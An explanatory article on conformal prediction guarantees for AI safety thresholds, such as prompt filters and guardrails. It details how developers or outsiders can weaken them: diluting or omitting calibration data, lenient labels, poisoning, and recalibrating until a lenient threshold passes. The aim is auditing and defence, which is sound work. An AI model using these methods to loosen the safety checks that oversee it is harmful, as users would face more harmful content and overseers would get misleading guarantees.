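# How distribution-free guarantees on AI thresholds are gamed and broken

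## What does a distribution-free guarantee on an AI threshold promise?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for turning a predictive model's raw output into decisions with a bounded error rate. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it from the late 1990s onward. The user picks an error rate, say 10%, and the method computes a cut-off from a set of labelled examples. A short proof shows that errors will, on average, occur no more often than the chosen rate. Statisticians call this guarantee distribution-free because the proof assumes nothing about the shape of the data. The guarantee doesn't require a bell curve or a theory of how people write, and it holds for a finite sample of any size.

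AI developers often have to choose thresholds. A safety filter scores each prompt and blocks those above a threshold, and a medical classifier abstains when its confidence falls below one. Developers usually tune the threshold on validation data and hope that the error rate carries over to new data. Conformal methods instead prove a bound on the error rate that holds under certain conditions.

### The threshold, from ranks

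For example, a developer might put a filter in front of a chatbot. A model scores every incoming prompt for harm, and the filter blocks any prompt that scores at or above a threshold. The miss rate is the share of harmful prompts that score below the threshold and get through. The developer has a calibration set of 1,000 prompts that reviewers have labelled harmful and that played no part in training the model. The developer wants a miss rate of at most 10%, and this limit is called the target level, or alpha.

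Counting ranks gives the exact threshold, which is close to the value that 10% of the calibration prompts fall below.

The developer scores the 1,000 prompts and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. Now a new harmful prompt arrives with a score of its own, which makes 1,001 scores. Suppose that the new prompt resembles the others in the sense that shuffling all 1,001 together would leave their joint probabilities unchanged. Then the new score has no special place in the order. It is as likely to be the lowest as the highest or the 437th, and each rank has probability 1/1001, leaving ties aside for a moment. The new score falls below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when its own rank among the 1,001 is k or lower. So:

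P(a new harmful prompt scores below the k-th smallest calibration score) = k / 1001

The developer needs this probability to be at most 0.10 and otherwise wants the highest possible threshold, since a higher threshold blocks fewer harmless prompts. The largest whole number k that works is 100, so the threshold is the 100th smallest score, and a new harmful prompt scores below it with probability 100/1001, or 9.99%. With n calibration examples and a maximum allowed probability of alpha, k is alpha × (n + 1), rounded down.

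The filter blocks any prompt that scores at or above the threshold, so a new prompt that ties with the threshold counts as caught. Ties can therefore only lower the probability of a miss below 9.99%.

The obvious threshold, the 101st smallest score, has exactly 100 of the 1,000 calibration prompts below it and a miss probability of 101/1001, just over the 10% target. The excess is negligible with 1,000 prompts, but with ten the same shortcut gives a miss probability of 2/11, or 18%. With eight prompts or fewer, the correct rule returns k = 0, so no calibration score is low enough to serve as the threshold, and the filter has to block everything to keep its guarantee.

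This procedure is called split conformal prediction because it splits the training data from the calibration data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives the same proof for classifiers that output a prediction set, a list of labels meant to contain the right one. Coverage is the share of cases in which the list contains the right label, or one minus the error rate. The paper's scores run in the opposite direction, so its method would use the 901st smallest score, which is the 100th largest.

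The shuffling assumption is called exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines it as the property that every reordering of the data has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one source have this property, and so do random draws without replacement from a finite pool. If a company draws 1,001 prompts at random from last year's log of harmful prompts, calibrates on 1,000 and tests on the last, exchangeability holds however unusual the log is. The random draw doesn't make next year's prompts exchangeable with these, because they weren't in the log.

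The argument does not depend on how good the score is. If the score were random noise, the filter would block about 90% of harmful prompts and about 90% of harmless ones too. The guarantee would still hold, but a better score would make the filter more useful. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) also separates the guarantee from usefulness, for a system that routes some inputs to simpler, interpretable models. Adjusting the routing score to be a more accurate probability cut its average calibration error from 0.18 to 0.06, but changed the share of inputs routed by at most 2.5 percentage points, and the bound always held. How well the score ranked the inputs mattered far more.

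The guarantee in the running example also covers only harmful prompts, because the calibration set contains nothing else. It doesn't limit how many harmless prompts the filter blocks, or what share of the prompts it lets through are harmful, since that share depends on how common harmful prompts are among all incoming prompts.

### One threshold and the average threshold

The 9.99% is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new prompt. If a developer repeatedly collected 1,000 fresh harmful prompts, set a threshold and tested it on a single new prompt, at most 10% of the test prompts would get through over many rounds. Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee. Real developers calibrate once and then run the filter on millions of prompts, so the share of harmful prompts that get through depends on the one calibration set they drew.

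That one threshold has a fixed miss rate, which the developer does not know. But if the prompts are independent draws from one source and no scores tie, we know exactly how the miss rate varies between calibration sets. Under those conditions, the percentiles of the 1,000 scores among all harmful prompts behave like 1,000 random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the threshold's miss rate is the 100th smallest. It therefore follows a Beta distribution with parameters 100 and 901 (in general, k and n + 1 − k), a result that Angelopoulos and Bates credit to Vovk. Ties can only lower the miss rate.

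The Beta(100, 901) distribution has a mean of 100/1001 and a standard deviation of about 0.0095, so most thresholds will have a true miss rate between 8% and 12%. Even among properly made thresholds, about 48.5% have a miss rate above the 10% target, about 14% have one above 11%, and about 2% have one above 12%.

A developer who wants assurance about the threshold actually deployed can ask for a different guarantee with two numbers. The target level alpha stays at 10%, and the failure probability delta is the largest allowed chance, over the draw of the calibration set, that the true miss rate exceeds alpha. The miss rate at the k-th smallest score exceeds 10% exactly when fewer than k of the 1,000 calibration prompts come from the lowest-scoring 10% of all harmful prompts. The number that do is binomial, with 1,000 trials and success probability 0.10. For delta = 0.05, the developer needs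 the largest k for which this number falls below k at most 5% of the time. That is k = 85, where the chance is 4.85%, since at k = 86 it is 6.07%. The threshold therefore drops from the 100th smallest score to the 85th, which lowers the average miss rate to about 8.5% but blocks more harmless prompts.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates also give a simpler bound that needs no Beta tables: the miss rate exceeds its target by some margin Δ with probability at most e^(−2nΔ²). The exact calculation is still worth the trouble, because with the simpler bound the developer would have to lower the threshold to roughly the 61st smallest score for the same assurance.

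The following figures come from the same binomial calculation, always with alpha = 0.10 and delta = 0.05.

| Harmful prompts in calibration set | Rank for the marginal guarantee | Standard deviation of miss rate | Chance that miss rate exceeds 10% | Rank for the high-probability guarantee | Average miss rate at that rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1st | 8.3 points | 34.9% | none (block everything) | 0% |
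| 100 | 10th | 3.0 points | 45.1% | 5th | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 100th | 0.95 points | 48.5% | 85th | 8.5% |
| 10,000 | 1,000th | 0.30 points | 49.5% | 951st | 9.5% |

With more data, the chance that a marginally calibrated threshold's miss rate exceeds the 10% target rises slowly toward one half, because the miss rates cluster more tightly around a mean just under 10%. The size of the excess shrinks.

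When the calibration set is small, coverage can fall well below the target. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) repeatedly calibrated a classifier of tissue images on small samples, aiming for 90% coverage. Average coverage was above 90%, as the theorem requires. But 19% of the calibrations on ten images gave less than 85% coverage, almost exactly what the Beta law implies (0.85 to the tenth power is 19.7%), and the shortfall disappeared only at 200 images. They object that the phrase "valid for any sample size" encourages people to calibrate on too little data and then never recalibrate. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection from engineering, where a model's error may have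 to be bounded separately for each region of an aircraft. They propose reporting a guarantee for the single calibrated predictor.

The objection seems right, and it can apply to the running example even with 1,000 prompts. A developer who wants a separate threshold for each of 20 kinds of harm has only about 50 prompts for each, and a standard deviation of about four points. Keeping a single threshold creates a different problem, because the guarantee also averages over kinds of prompt. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to another. A method that is always right about the first group and always wrong about the second has 90% coverage. Likewise, a filter could catch every harmful prompt in English and none in some rarer language, and still meet its target.

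The high-probability guarantee also requires stronger assumptions. Exchangeability is enough for the marginal guarantee, but the Beta law and every result derived from it require independent draws, because without independence the distribution of the calibration scores may not get close to the true one.

### Relatives of the method, and its uses in AI

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from yes-or-no errors to the expected value of any bounded loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, such as the fraction of a tumour's pixels that a segmentation model misses. Its rule picks the least cautious setting at which the average of the n calibration losses and one worst-case loss, which stands in for the unseen case, is at most alpha. This rule can fail by a wide margin if the loss sometimes rises as the setting becomes more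 cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) covers such cases by requiring a stable algorithm instead of a loss that never rises.

Much of this literature uses the language of hypothesis tests. A p-value is a number between 0 and 1 that, if the hypothesis is true, falls at or below any level t with probability at most t. The filter's hypothesis is that a new prompt belongs with the harmful ones. To calculate the prompt's p-value, one is added to the number of calibration scores at or below the new score, and the sum is divided by 1,001. The filter lets through exactly the prompts with a p-value of 0.10 or less. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one if the hypothesis is true, so the probability of a value of 20 or more is then at most 1 in 20. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, however they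 depend on each other, but the average of several p-values is not always a p-value.

These guarantees were hard to apply to language models at first, because nobody can list every possible answer and keep the plausible ones. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) instead sample answers one at a time, discard any that are poor or too similar to an earlier one, and stop once a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. They calibrate the three thresholds, for quality, similarity and confidence, together so that, with probability 1 − delta over the calibration data, the set contains an acceptable answer at the promised rate. Because they try many combinations of thresholds on one calibration set, they use Learn then Test, which treats each combination as a hypothesis to test.

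In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) have a guardrail model check a language model's text for unsafe content, claim by claim, as the model writes it. When the guardrail flags a claim, the system backs up and tries again, and a conformal calculation gives an upper bound on the risk of the result. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses conformal risk control to limit how often a safety mechanism interferes with text that was already safe.

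*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes a phishing filter calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails to limit how many legitimate emails it flags, which is nearly the mirror image of the running example. The target was 1%. With scores from Claude Sonnet 4, a threshold tuned on validation data flagged 4.0% of legitimate test emails. The conformal threshold flagged 0.8%, but the share of phishing and spam caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, the tuned threshold caught 88.7% and the conformal threshold only 56.4%, too few to deploy. GPT-4o returned just ten distinct scores, so the threshold could move only in big jumps, and the nearest setting that satisfied the guarantee was far too strict. Averaging three randomised runs gave a finer scale and raised the catch rate to 73.2%. Both models are old now, but any score with only a handful of values will have this problem.

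### What the proof needs

The first condition is exchangeability, which can easily fail unnoticed. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) gives an example from a guardrail for AI agents that compares texts for similarity. Its calibrated threshold raised no alerts on 192 legitimate calibration cases for either of two models. If new cases had been exchangeable with those, the rank argument would have capped the expected alert rate at 1 in 193, about half a percent. On new legitimate cases with different request templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. Bista and colleagues note that if the calibration and deployment distributions differ by at most ε in total variation (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event), the error bound rises from alpha to at most alpha + ε. However, a developer seldom knows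 ε.

The developer must also fix the score before looking at the calibration set. Suppose engineers adjust the model until it gives those 1,000 harmful prompts high scores. The prompts now score higher than fresh ones would, so a new prompt is more likely to land near the bottom of the order, and counting ranks no longer gives the correct probability. Bista and colleagues therefore prescribe training, validating, freezing the score, calibrating on separate data and deploying, in that order. Every update to the model requires a fresh calibration set.

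The guarantee also requires the developer to calibrate only once. The average behind the 9.99% includes both lucky and unlucky calibration draws, so it no longer applies if the developer recalibrates until the result looks good, because the deployed threshold is then not a random draw.

The guarantee also requires a single configuration, meaning one complete choice of model version, prompt, score and threshold. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates give an exercise in which an analyst calibrates two models on the same data and keeps whichever has the lower error on that data. Even if the data are exchangeable, the coverage guarantee no longer holds, because the analyst has used the calibration set to choose the model as well as the threshold.

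Finally, the labels have to measure the harm that people care about. In C-SafeGen, the risk of a text is one minus the probability that the guardrail model assigns to "safe", so the certified bound applies to the guardrail's own rating. A dangerous text that the guardrail rates as safe counts as safe in the certificate. Human labels cause the same problem in the running example, where harmful prompts that the reviewers failed to recognise never entered the calibration set, so the 10% does not apply to them. Each of these conditions can fail by accident or because someone with a stake in the threshold makes it fail.

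## What happens when the developer chooses the calibration data?

The rank argument works for any source of prompts, as long as the calibration prompts and the new prompt both come from it. In the running example, whoever collects the 1,000 harmful prompts chooses the source, and the 10% guarantee then holds for new prompts from that source.

### Leaving out a kind of prompt

Suppose that 10% of the harmful prompts that users send are of a kind the developer never collected, such as requests disguised as fiction. The filter misses 10% of the familiar kinds, as promised, and 60% of the disguised ones. Its true miss rate is:

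0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.15

That is 15%, one and a half times the target. In general, if a share w of harmful prompts is absent from the calibration population and the filter misses a share m of them, the overall miss rate exceeds the target by w × (m − alpha). If every disguised prompt got through, the miss rate would be 19%. The developer could compensate by aiming for fewer misses among the familiar prompts, but this soon becomes impossible as the absent share grows. If 10% of harmful prompts are absent and might all get through, the filter would have to catch every familiar prompt to keep the overall rate at 10%.

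Rewording alone can make a classifier much less accurate. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, a 2026 paper, describes a small model trained on plainly worded prompts to sort them into one safe class and 13 categories of risk. The model correctly classified about 79% of plain prompts and 59% of adversarially reworded ones. These figures cover all 14 classes, so they aren't miss rates, but a filter calibrated only on plain prompts would be exposed to the same kind of drop.

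A developer can leave prompts out by accident. The log of prompts that an older filter blocked is a convenient source of harmful examples, but it contains none of the prompts that got past that filter, and those may well be hard for the new filter to catch too.

A developer who wants a permissive filter can also keep the hard prompts and dilute them with easy ones. Suppose users send only subtle harmful prompts, and the developer fills part of the calibration set with blatant ones that always score above the threshold. The threshold is still the 100th smallest of 1,000 scores, but the 100 lowest scores now all belong to subtle prompts. If 500 of the 1,000 prompts are subtle, a new subtle prompt falls below the threshold with probability 100/501.

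| Blatant prompts in calibration set | Subtle prompts in calibration set | Miss rate on subtle prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10.0% |
| 250 | 750 | 13.3% |
| 500 | 500 | 20.0% |
| 750 | 250 | 39.8% |
| 900 | 100 | 99.0% |

Every label in the diluted set is correct, and the guarantee holds for a population with that mix. The developer gets a higher threshold and blocks fewer harmless prompts.

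Testing on more data from the same collection won't reveal the problem. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies guardrails against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. On two datasets, with targets of 10%, 20% and 30%, every certified guardrail kept its missed-attack rate at or below the target on an untouched test split. This is good evidence that the calibration worked, but not that the datasets resemble the attacks a deployed system will face, because any kind of attack missing from a dataset is also missing from its test split.

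Calibrating on the wrong population can also make a threshold too cautious. *Green SARC* (2026), which concerns limits on the cost and carbon emissions of AI agents, calibrated a bound on short conversations and applied it to long ones. Coverage was 98.8% against a target of 90%, so the system needlessly rejected work. Developers have a commercial reason to notice and fix a threshold that is too cautious, but much less reason to look for errors that make it too lenient, which make their product look better.

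### Why the error is hard to bound

A harmful prompt scoring below the threshold is a single event, so its probability in the deployment population can exceed its probability in the calibration population by at most the total variation distance between the two. This distance is the ε in Bista and colleagues' bound. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the bound this way for coverage. In the example with disguised prompts, the distance is 0.10 because a tenth of the deployment population never occurs in the calibration population. The bound therefore allows a miss rate of up to 20%, while the actual rate was 15%.

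The total variation bound on the change in the error rate is often very loose. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the exact change as the difference between the shares of the two score distributions that fall below the threshold. Harmful prompts in French and in Korean have almost no text in common, so the total variation distance between the two populations is close to 1, its maximum. But the filter might still score them alike, and then the error rate wouldn't change. In simulations with normal distributions, *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) found the bound too weak in general.

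Developers seldom know the distance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* points out that it is impractical to estimate without the probability densities of both populations, and nobody has those for prompts. Nearly every long prompt is unique, so even two samples of the same traffic would seem to have little in common. Before launch there is no traffic to sample, and after launch nobody has labelled the harmful prompts that got through. A developer who had a labelled random sample of them could calibrate on it instead. The same paper proposes other bounds that need only unlabelled deployment data, but in the running example someone would first have to separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, which amounts to labelling them.

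If the developer knows how the calibration and deployment populations differ, reweighting can restore the guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that it holds when each calibration example is weighted by how common its type is in deployment divided by how common it is in calibration. Suppose disguised prompts make up 1% of the calibration population and 10% of the deployment population, and the two populations are otherwise alike. Each disguised prompt then gets a weight of 10 and each other prompt a weight of about 0.91, so one disguised prompt counts as much as 11 others. In a calibration set of 1,000 prompts, about ten would carry a tenth of the total weight, and the threshold would depend heavily on which ten were sampled. The theorem also requires every type of deployment prompt to have some chance of appearing in calibration, because a type the developer left out has no examples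 to reweight.

### A kidney-disease model in a second hospital

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, gives an example of how large the failure can be. Eniolade trained five standard classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease, using the records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, with 279 for training, 60 for calibration and 61 for testing. The target was 90% coverage. Depending on the classifier, coverage was 80% to 98% on the test patients but only 21% to 25% on 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

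The 80% coverage came from logistic regression. Eniolade attributes it to that model's inaccurate probabilities, but the guarantee holds even for poor scores. Chance is a simpler explanation. Kladny and colleagues showed how widely coverage varies when calibration sets are small, and with 60 calibration patients and 61 test patients, the measured coverage here has a standard deviation of about five percentage points.

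Sampling error can't explain the Boston results. Even with only 97 patients, it is around nine percentage points either way, and coverage fell about 65 points short. The Boston data differed from the Indian data in two ways. Only 23.7% of the Boston patients (23 people) had the disease, compared with 62.5% of the Indian patients. Boston also had no record of seven of the 24 inputs, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian training data. The classifiers had ranked the Indian test patients perfectly, but their rankings in Boston were close to random. Logistic regression gave every Boston patient exactly one label and was right for 23.7% of them, the same share it would have got right by labelling all 97 ill.

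The Boston patients come from a public demonstration dataset meant for developing software, and Eniolade presents the comparison as a stress test, not as an estimate of clinical performance. The missing inputs may explain much of the collapse, so the study is weak evidence about how often thresholds fail in a new hospital. The study involves no attempt to mislead, but a vendor who published only the Indian results could have truthfully reported that four of the five classifiers exceeded their target.

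### Groups hidden in the average

Even when the calibration set matches deployment perfectly, the average miss rate can hide poor performance for one group, such as speakers of a rarer language. If that group writes a tenth of the harmful prompts, and the filter misses 91% of theirs and 1% of the rest, it misses 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10% overall, so a guarantee that it misses at most 10% on average still holds.

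An average like this also depends on the mix of groups. If the group with the higher miss rate grows from a tenth of harmful prompts to a fifth, the overall miss rate rises from 10% to 19% with no change to the filter.

The remedy is to meet the target in each group separately, so that the guarantee still holds however the mix of those groups changes. But Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that prediction sets then become very large unless every group has plenty of calibration data. They also show that the strongest version, a useful guarantee for each possible input, is impossible in general without further assumptions.

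Someone still has to define the groups, and a developer who must report results by language could combine a badly served dialect with a widely spoken language and meet the target for the combined group. A developer could also train a model to report low confidence on certain people's cases so that it abstains on them.

### Labels from a lenient judge

The guarantee covers only prompts that the reviewer would call harmful, so its coverage depends on who labels them. Suppose a lenient reviewer recognises 80% of harmful prompts, and the filter misses 10% of those and 40% of the rest. The true miss rate is then 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40, or 16%.

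A strict reviewer who labels some harmless prompts as harmful causes the opposite error. If 50 of the 1,000 calibration prompts are actually harmless and have the lowest scores, the 100th smallest score is only the 50th smallest among the 950 harmful ones. The miss rate falls to 50/951, or 5.3%, and the filter blocks more harmless prompts than it needs to.

This difference helps explain why research on labelling errors can sound reassuring. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) found that noisy calibration labels usually make conformal methods too cautious, and argued that users can generally feel safe with them except in a few cases of adversarial noise. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) considers a wider range of errors and finds that coverage can be above or below the target. Random mistakes tend to add badly fitting examples to the calibration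 set, which makes the threshold more cautious. A lenient reviewer's mistakes aren't random, because they remove the subtle cases. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how to recover the correct threshold when the error rates are known, but its method assumes that, among examples with the same true label, mistakes are unrelated to the input, which is false when a reviewer overlooks subtle harm.

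Human labels are expensive, so developers often have a language model do the judging. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how lenient such judges can be on a task unrelated to safety. They had 14 language models check AI-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then compared the verdicts with those of human experts. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A majority vote did no better, catching 19% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges called it invalid caught 31%. These models are now old, and newer judges may be stricter.

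Safety judges err in both directions. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a model's verdicts with human ones on 500 responses and found that the model missed 3 of 186 unsafe responses and flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), using 6,442 human-verified samples, found that judges substantially overstate how often attacks on AI systems succeed. But *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of responses could raise the share of harmful ones judged safe by up to 24 percentage points. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges recognise explicit harms such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A developer who relied on judges to build a calibration set would therefore include too little bad financial advice, which is another case of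 the omitted-kind problem.

Checking that a judge gives consistent answers doesn't solve this. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found judges that were almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs but strongly favoured either the first or the second answer because of its position. *SCOPE* (2026) lets the judge abstain when it is unsure, to limit errors among the verdicts it accepts. This helps with evaluation, but a developer who built a calibration set only from the accepted verdicts would discard the difficult prompts.

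A better remedy is to measure the judge's errors and correct for them. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this for a related task, certifying that a model's failure rate is below a limit. If the judge flags a share TPR of the real failures and a share FPR of the acceptable outputs, the failure rate it reports is:

reported rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

If a judge flags 25% of bad outputs and 4% of good ones, error rates like those Jain and colleagues found, a measured failure rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of about 29%. The strict judge in *SARSteer* flagged 13.7% of safe responses, so with that judge even a system with no failures would exceed a 10% limit.

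Feng and colleagues estimate the two rates from a small set of outputs with human labels, convert the limit with the formula, and then tighten it to allow for uncertainty in the estimates. This correction can make it harder to certify a system with the judge than with the human labels alone. Suppose a developer has 10,000 judge labels and 500 human ones, including 50 failures, and wants to certify a failure rate below 10% with a 5% chance of error. If the judge catches 80% of failures and flags 5% of good outputs, a system has an even chance of passing when its true failure rate is about 7.5%. Using only the 500 human labels would raise that to about 7.8%. A judge that caught 95% and flagged 1% would raise it to 8.9%. The 5% chance of error is approximate, because the proof relies on a normal approximation that may be poor with few human labels or few failures.

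The human labels can be wrong too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that if a developer treats them as the truth, the judge's measured accuracy is its agreement with the human annotator. Correcting for that requires knowing the annotator's error rates and assuming that the annotator and the judge make mistakes independently. Independence seems doubtful for subtle harms, which both are likely to overlook.

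### Contamination by outsiders

Outsiders can also corrupt a calibration set, for instance by working as labellers or by posting text that the developer later collects. This happens before calibration and shifts the threshold itself, unlike an attack on the prompts given to the finished filter. The damage is easy to bound because the threshold depends only on the order of the scores.

Suppose an attacker can replace 20 of the 1,000 calibration prompts and wants the threshold as high as possible. The best plan is to replace the 20 lowest-scoring prompts with blatant ones that score very high. The threshold, which is the 100th smallest score, then rises to the score that was originally 120th. It can't go higher, because at most 99 of the scores still in the set lie below the threshold and the attacker removed at most 20, so at most 119 of the original scores lie below it. In general, altering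 k prompts moves the threshold by at most k ranks. The probability of a miss rises from 100/1001 to at most 120/1001, or 12.0%. The attacker does less damage than the developer did by leaving out the disguised prompts.

An attacker who can only add prompts is much weaker. Adding 20 blatant prompts makes a set of 1,020 and moves the threshold to the 102nd smallest score, which raises the miss probability to only 10.2%. Reaching 12% would take 200 additions. Corrupt labellers can do more by marking the 20 lowest-scoring harmful prompts as harmless, which removes those prompts from the set and moves the threshold to the score that was originally 118th smallest.

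A developer who is confident that outsiders altered at most 20 prompts can use the 80th smallest score instead of the 100th. Even after the worst tampering, that score is no higher than the 100th smallest score in the original data, so the 10% guarantee holds. If nobody tampered with the data, the miss rate is about 8%, and the filter blocks more harmless prompts than necessary.

*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) refines this defence. Its method searches through all the clean datasets that an attacker could have turned into the observed one and uses the most cautious threshold that any of them gives. The search accounts for how far each alteration can move a score, so the threshold needn't always drop by the full k ranks. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the prediction sets kept 90% coverage against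 the worst choice of two false labels, while the average set grew from 1.41 labels to 1.62. Protection against attackers who can slightly alter every calibration image required much larger sets, which averaged 7.32 of the ten possible labels at the larger of the two alteration sizes tested.

*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) protects individual predictions instead of the average. Its method splits the calibration set into separate parts and computes a threshold from each. Each part then votes on which labels to include in the prediction set. Inserting an image, deleting one or giving one a false label affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. Editing an image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

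With 22 parts and a 90% target, the rule accepts a label that gets at least 18 votes. A label with all 22 votes therefore survives four changes but not always five, while a label with no votes stays out even after 17. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 calibration images, over 93% of the prediction sets were certified not to lose any label after four changes, and over 87% were certified not to gain any after 15. Measured coverage was 90.2%, and the sets remained small.

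The main drawback of the voting method is the amount of data it needs. Each part needs at least nine examples for a 10% error rate, so 22 parts need at least 198, plus spares in case the attacker deletes any. Defending the training data as well is much harder. Scholten and Günnemann trained 100 classifiers on separate portions of it and used 40 calibration parts, and the average prediction set grew to 3.41 labels. They could certify only about 31% of the sets against losing a label when an attacker makes three changes to the training data and three to the calibration data.

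Both defences require the developer to assume a limit on the number of altered examples, which no one can confirm from the data. The defences also don't protect users from the developer, who can choose all 1,000 examples.

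## What happens when a developer recalibrates until the threshold passes?

A developer who draws every calibration prompt from the right population can still get a lenient threshold by calibrating more than once and throwing away the calibration sets that give strict thresholds. Similarly, a pass/fail test that wrongly passes an unsafe threshold one time in 20 will probably pass it eventually if the developer keeps trying. A developer can also calibrate once and choose what error rate to promise after seeing the result.

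### Keeping the highest of several thresholds

Suppose the developer collects 1,000 harmful prompts, computes the threshold and finds that it blocks too many harmless prompts. The developer repeats the process with new sets of 1,000 harmful prompts until it has 20 thresholds, then deploys the highest. As long as the scoring method stays the same, the highest threshold also has the highest true miss rate, so the developer can pick the most lenient threshold without knowing any of the miss rates.

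Each true miss rate follows the Beta distribution described earlier, which is close to normal. It is therefore roughly the mean, 9.99%, plus the standard deviation, 0.95 percentage points, times a standard normal number. The highest of M thresholds corresponds to the largest of M such numbers:

expected miss rate ≈ 9.99% + a(M) × 0.95 points

Here a(M) is the average of the largest of M independent standard normal draws. For M = 20 it is 1.87, which gives a miss rate of about 11.8%. The following figures use the exact Beta distribution.

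| Calibration sets drawn | Average miss rate of the highest threshold | Chance that it exceeds 10% | Chance that it exceeds 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 48.5% | 2% |
| 5 | 11.1% | 96% | 10% |
| 20 | 11.8% | over 99.9% | 35% |
| 100 | 12.5% | over 99.9% | 88% |

The average rises slowly because, for very large M, a(M) grows only like √(2 log M). Most of the gain comes from the first few redraws.

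A developer can redraw the calibration set without collecting new prompts. With 5,000 labelled prompts, they might calibrate on a random 1,000 and change the random seed to get a different set. These sets overlap, so their thresholds tend to be correlated, and the gain from redrawing is √(1 − 1,000/5,000), or about 0.89, times what it would be with fresh prompts for each draw. The best of 20 seeds still has an average miss rate of about 11.6%.

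The high-probability guarantee, which uses the 85th smallest score, provides some protection. But the highest of 20 such thresholds still has an average miss rate of 10.2%, and its miss rate exceeds 10% about 63% of the time, while the guarantee allows at most 5%.

Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis (2026), in *Replicable Conformal Prediction*, tested this kind of selection on synthetic data, with calibration sets of 5,000 examples and a coverage target of 90%. In each of 300 trials, they drew 20 calibration sets and kept the threshold with the lowest coverage. Coverage averaged 89.2%, compared with 90.0% without selection, a loss of 0.8 points. The formula predicts a loss of 0.79 points, which is 1.87 times the standard deviation of 0.42 points at that sample size. The loss is smaller than in the running example because larger calibration sets give more consistent thresholds.

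An auditor can't detect selection by checking whether honest calibration could have produced the deployed threshold, because any threshold a developer could select could also have come from a single lucky draw. Selected thresholds do have a different distribution, though. The highest of 20 thresholds falls, on average, at about the 95th percentile of honest thresholds. An auditor who flagged every threshold in the top 5% of the honest distribution would catch 64% of thresholds selected this way, but would also flag 5% of honest ones. To do this, the auditor would need to know the honest distribution, which the deployed threshold alone doesn't reveal.

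### Evidence from an AI leaderboard

AI companies have tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. The clearest documented case involves leaderboard scores, so it doesn't show that anyone has selected a conformal threshold this way.

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined its data in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that some companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only one score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, the provider that tested 27 versions made one public, and it ranked second on the leaderboard.

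Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to measure how much of a score is luck. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from private testing, but their paper gives it as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

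LMArena first responded that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison objected that this skips the main issue, because the company can choose which model to release after seeing all the scores. LMArena's longer reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, disputes the size of the effect. It points out that the simulated gain depends on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily, and puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also notes that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap.

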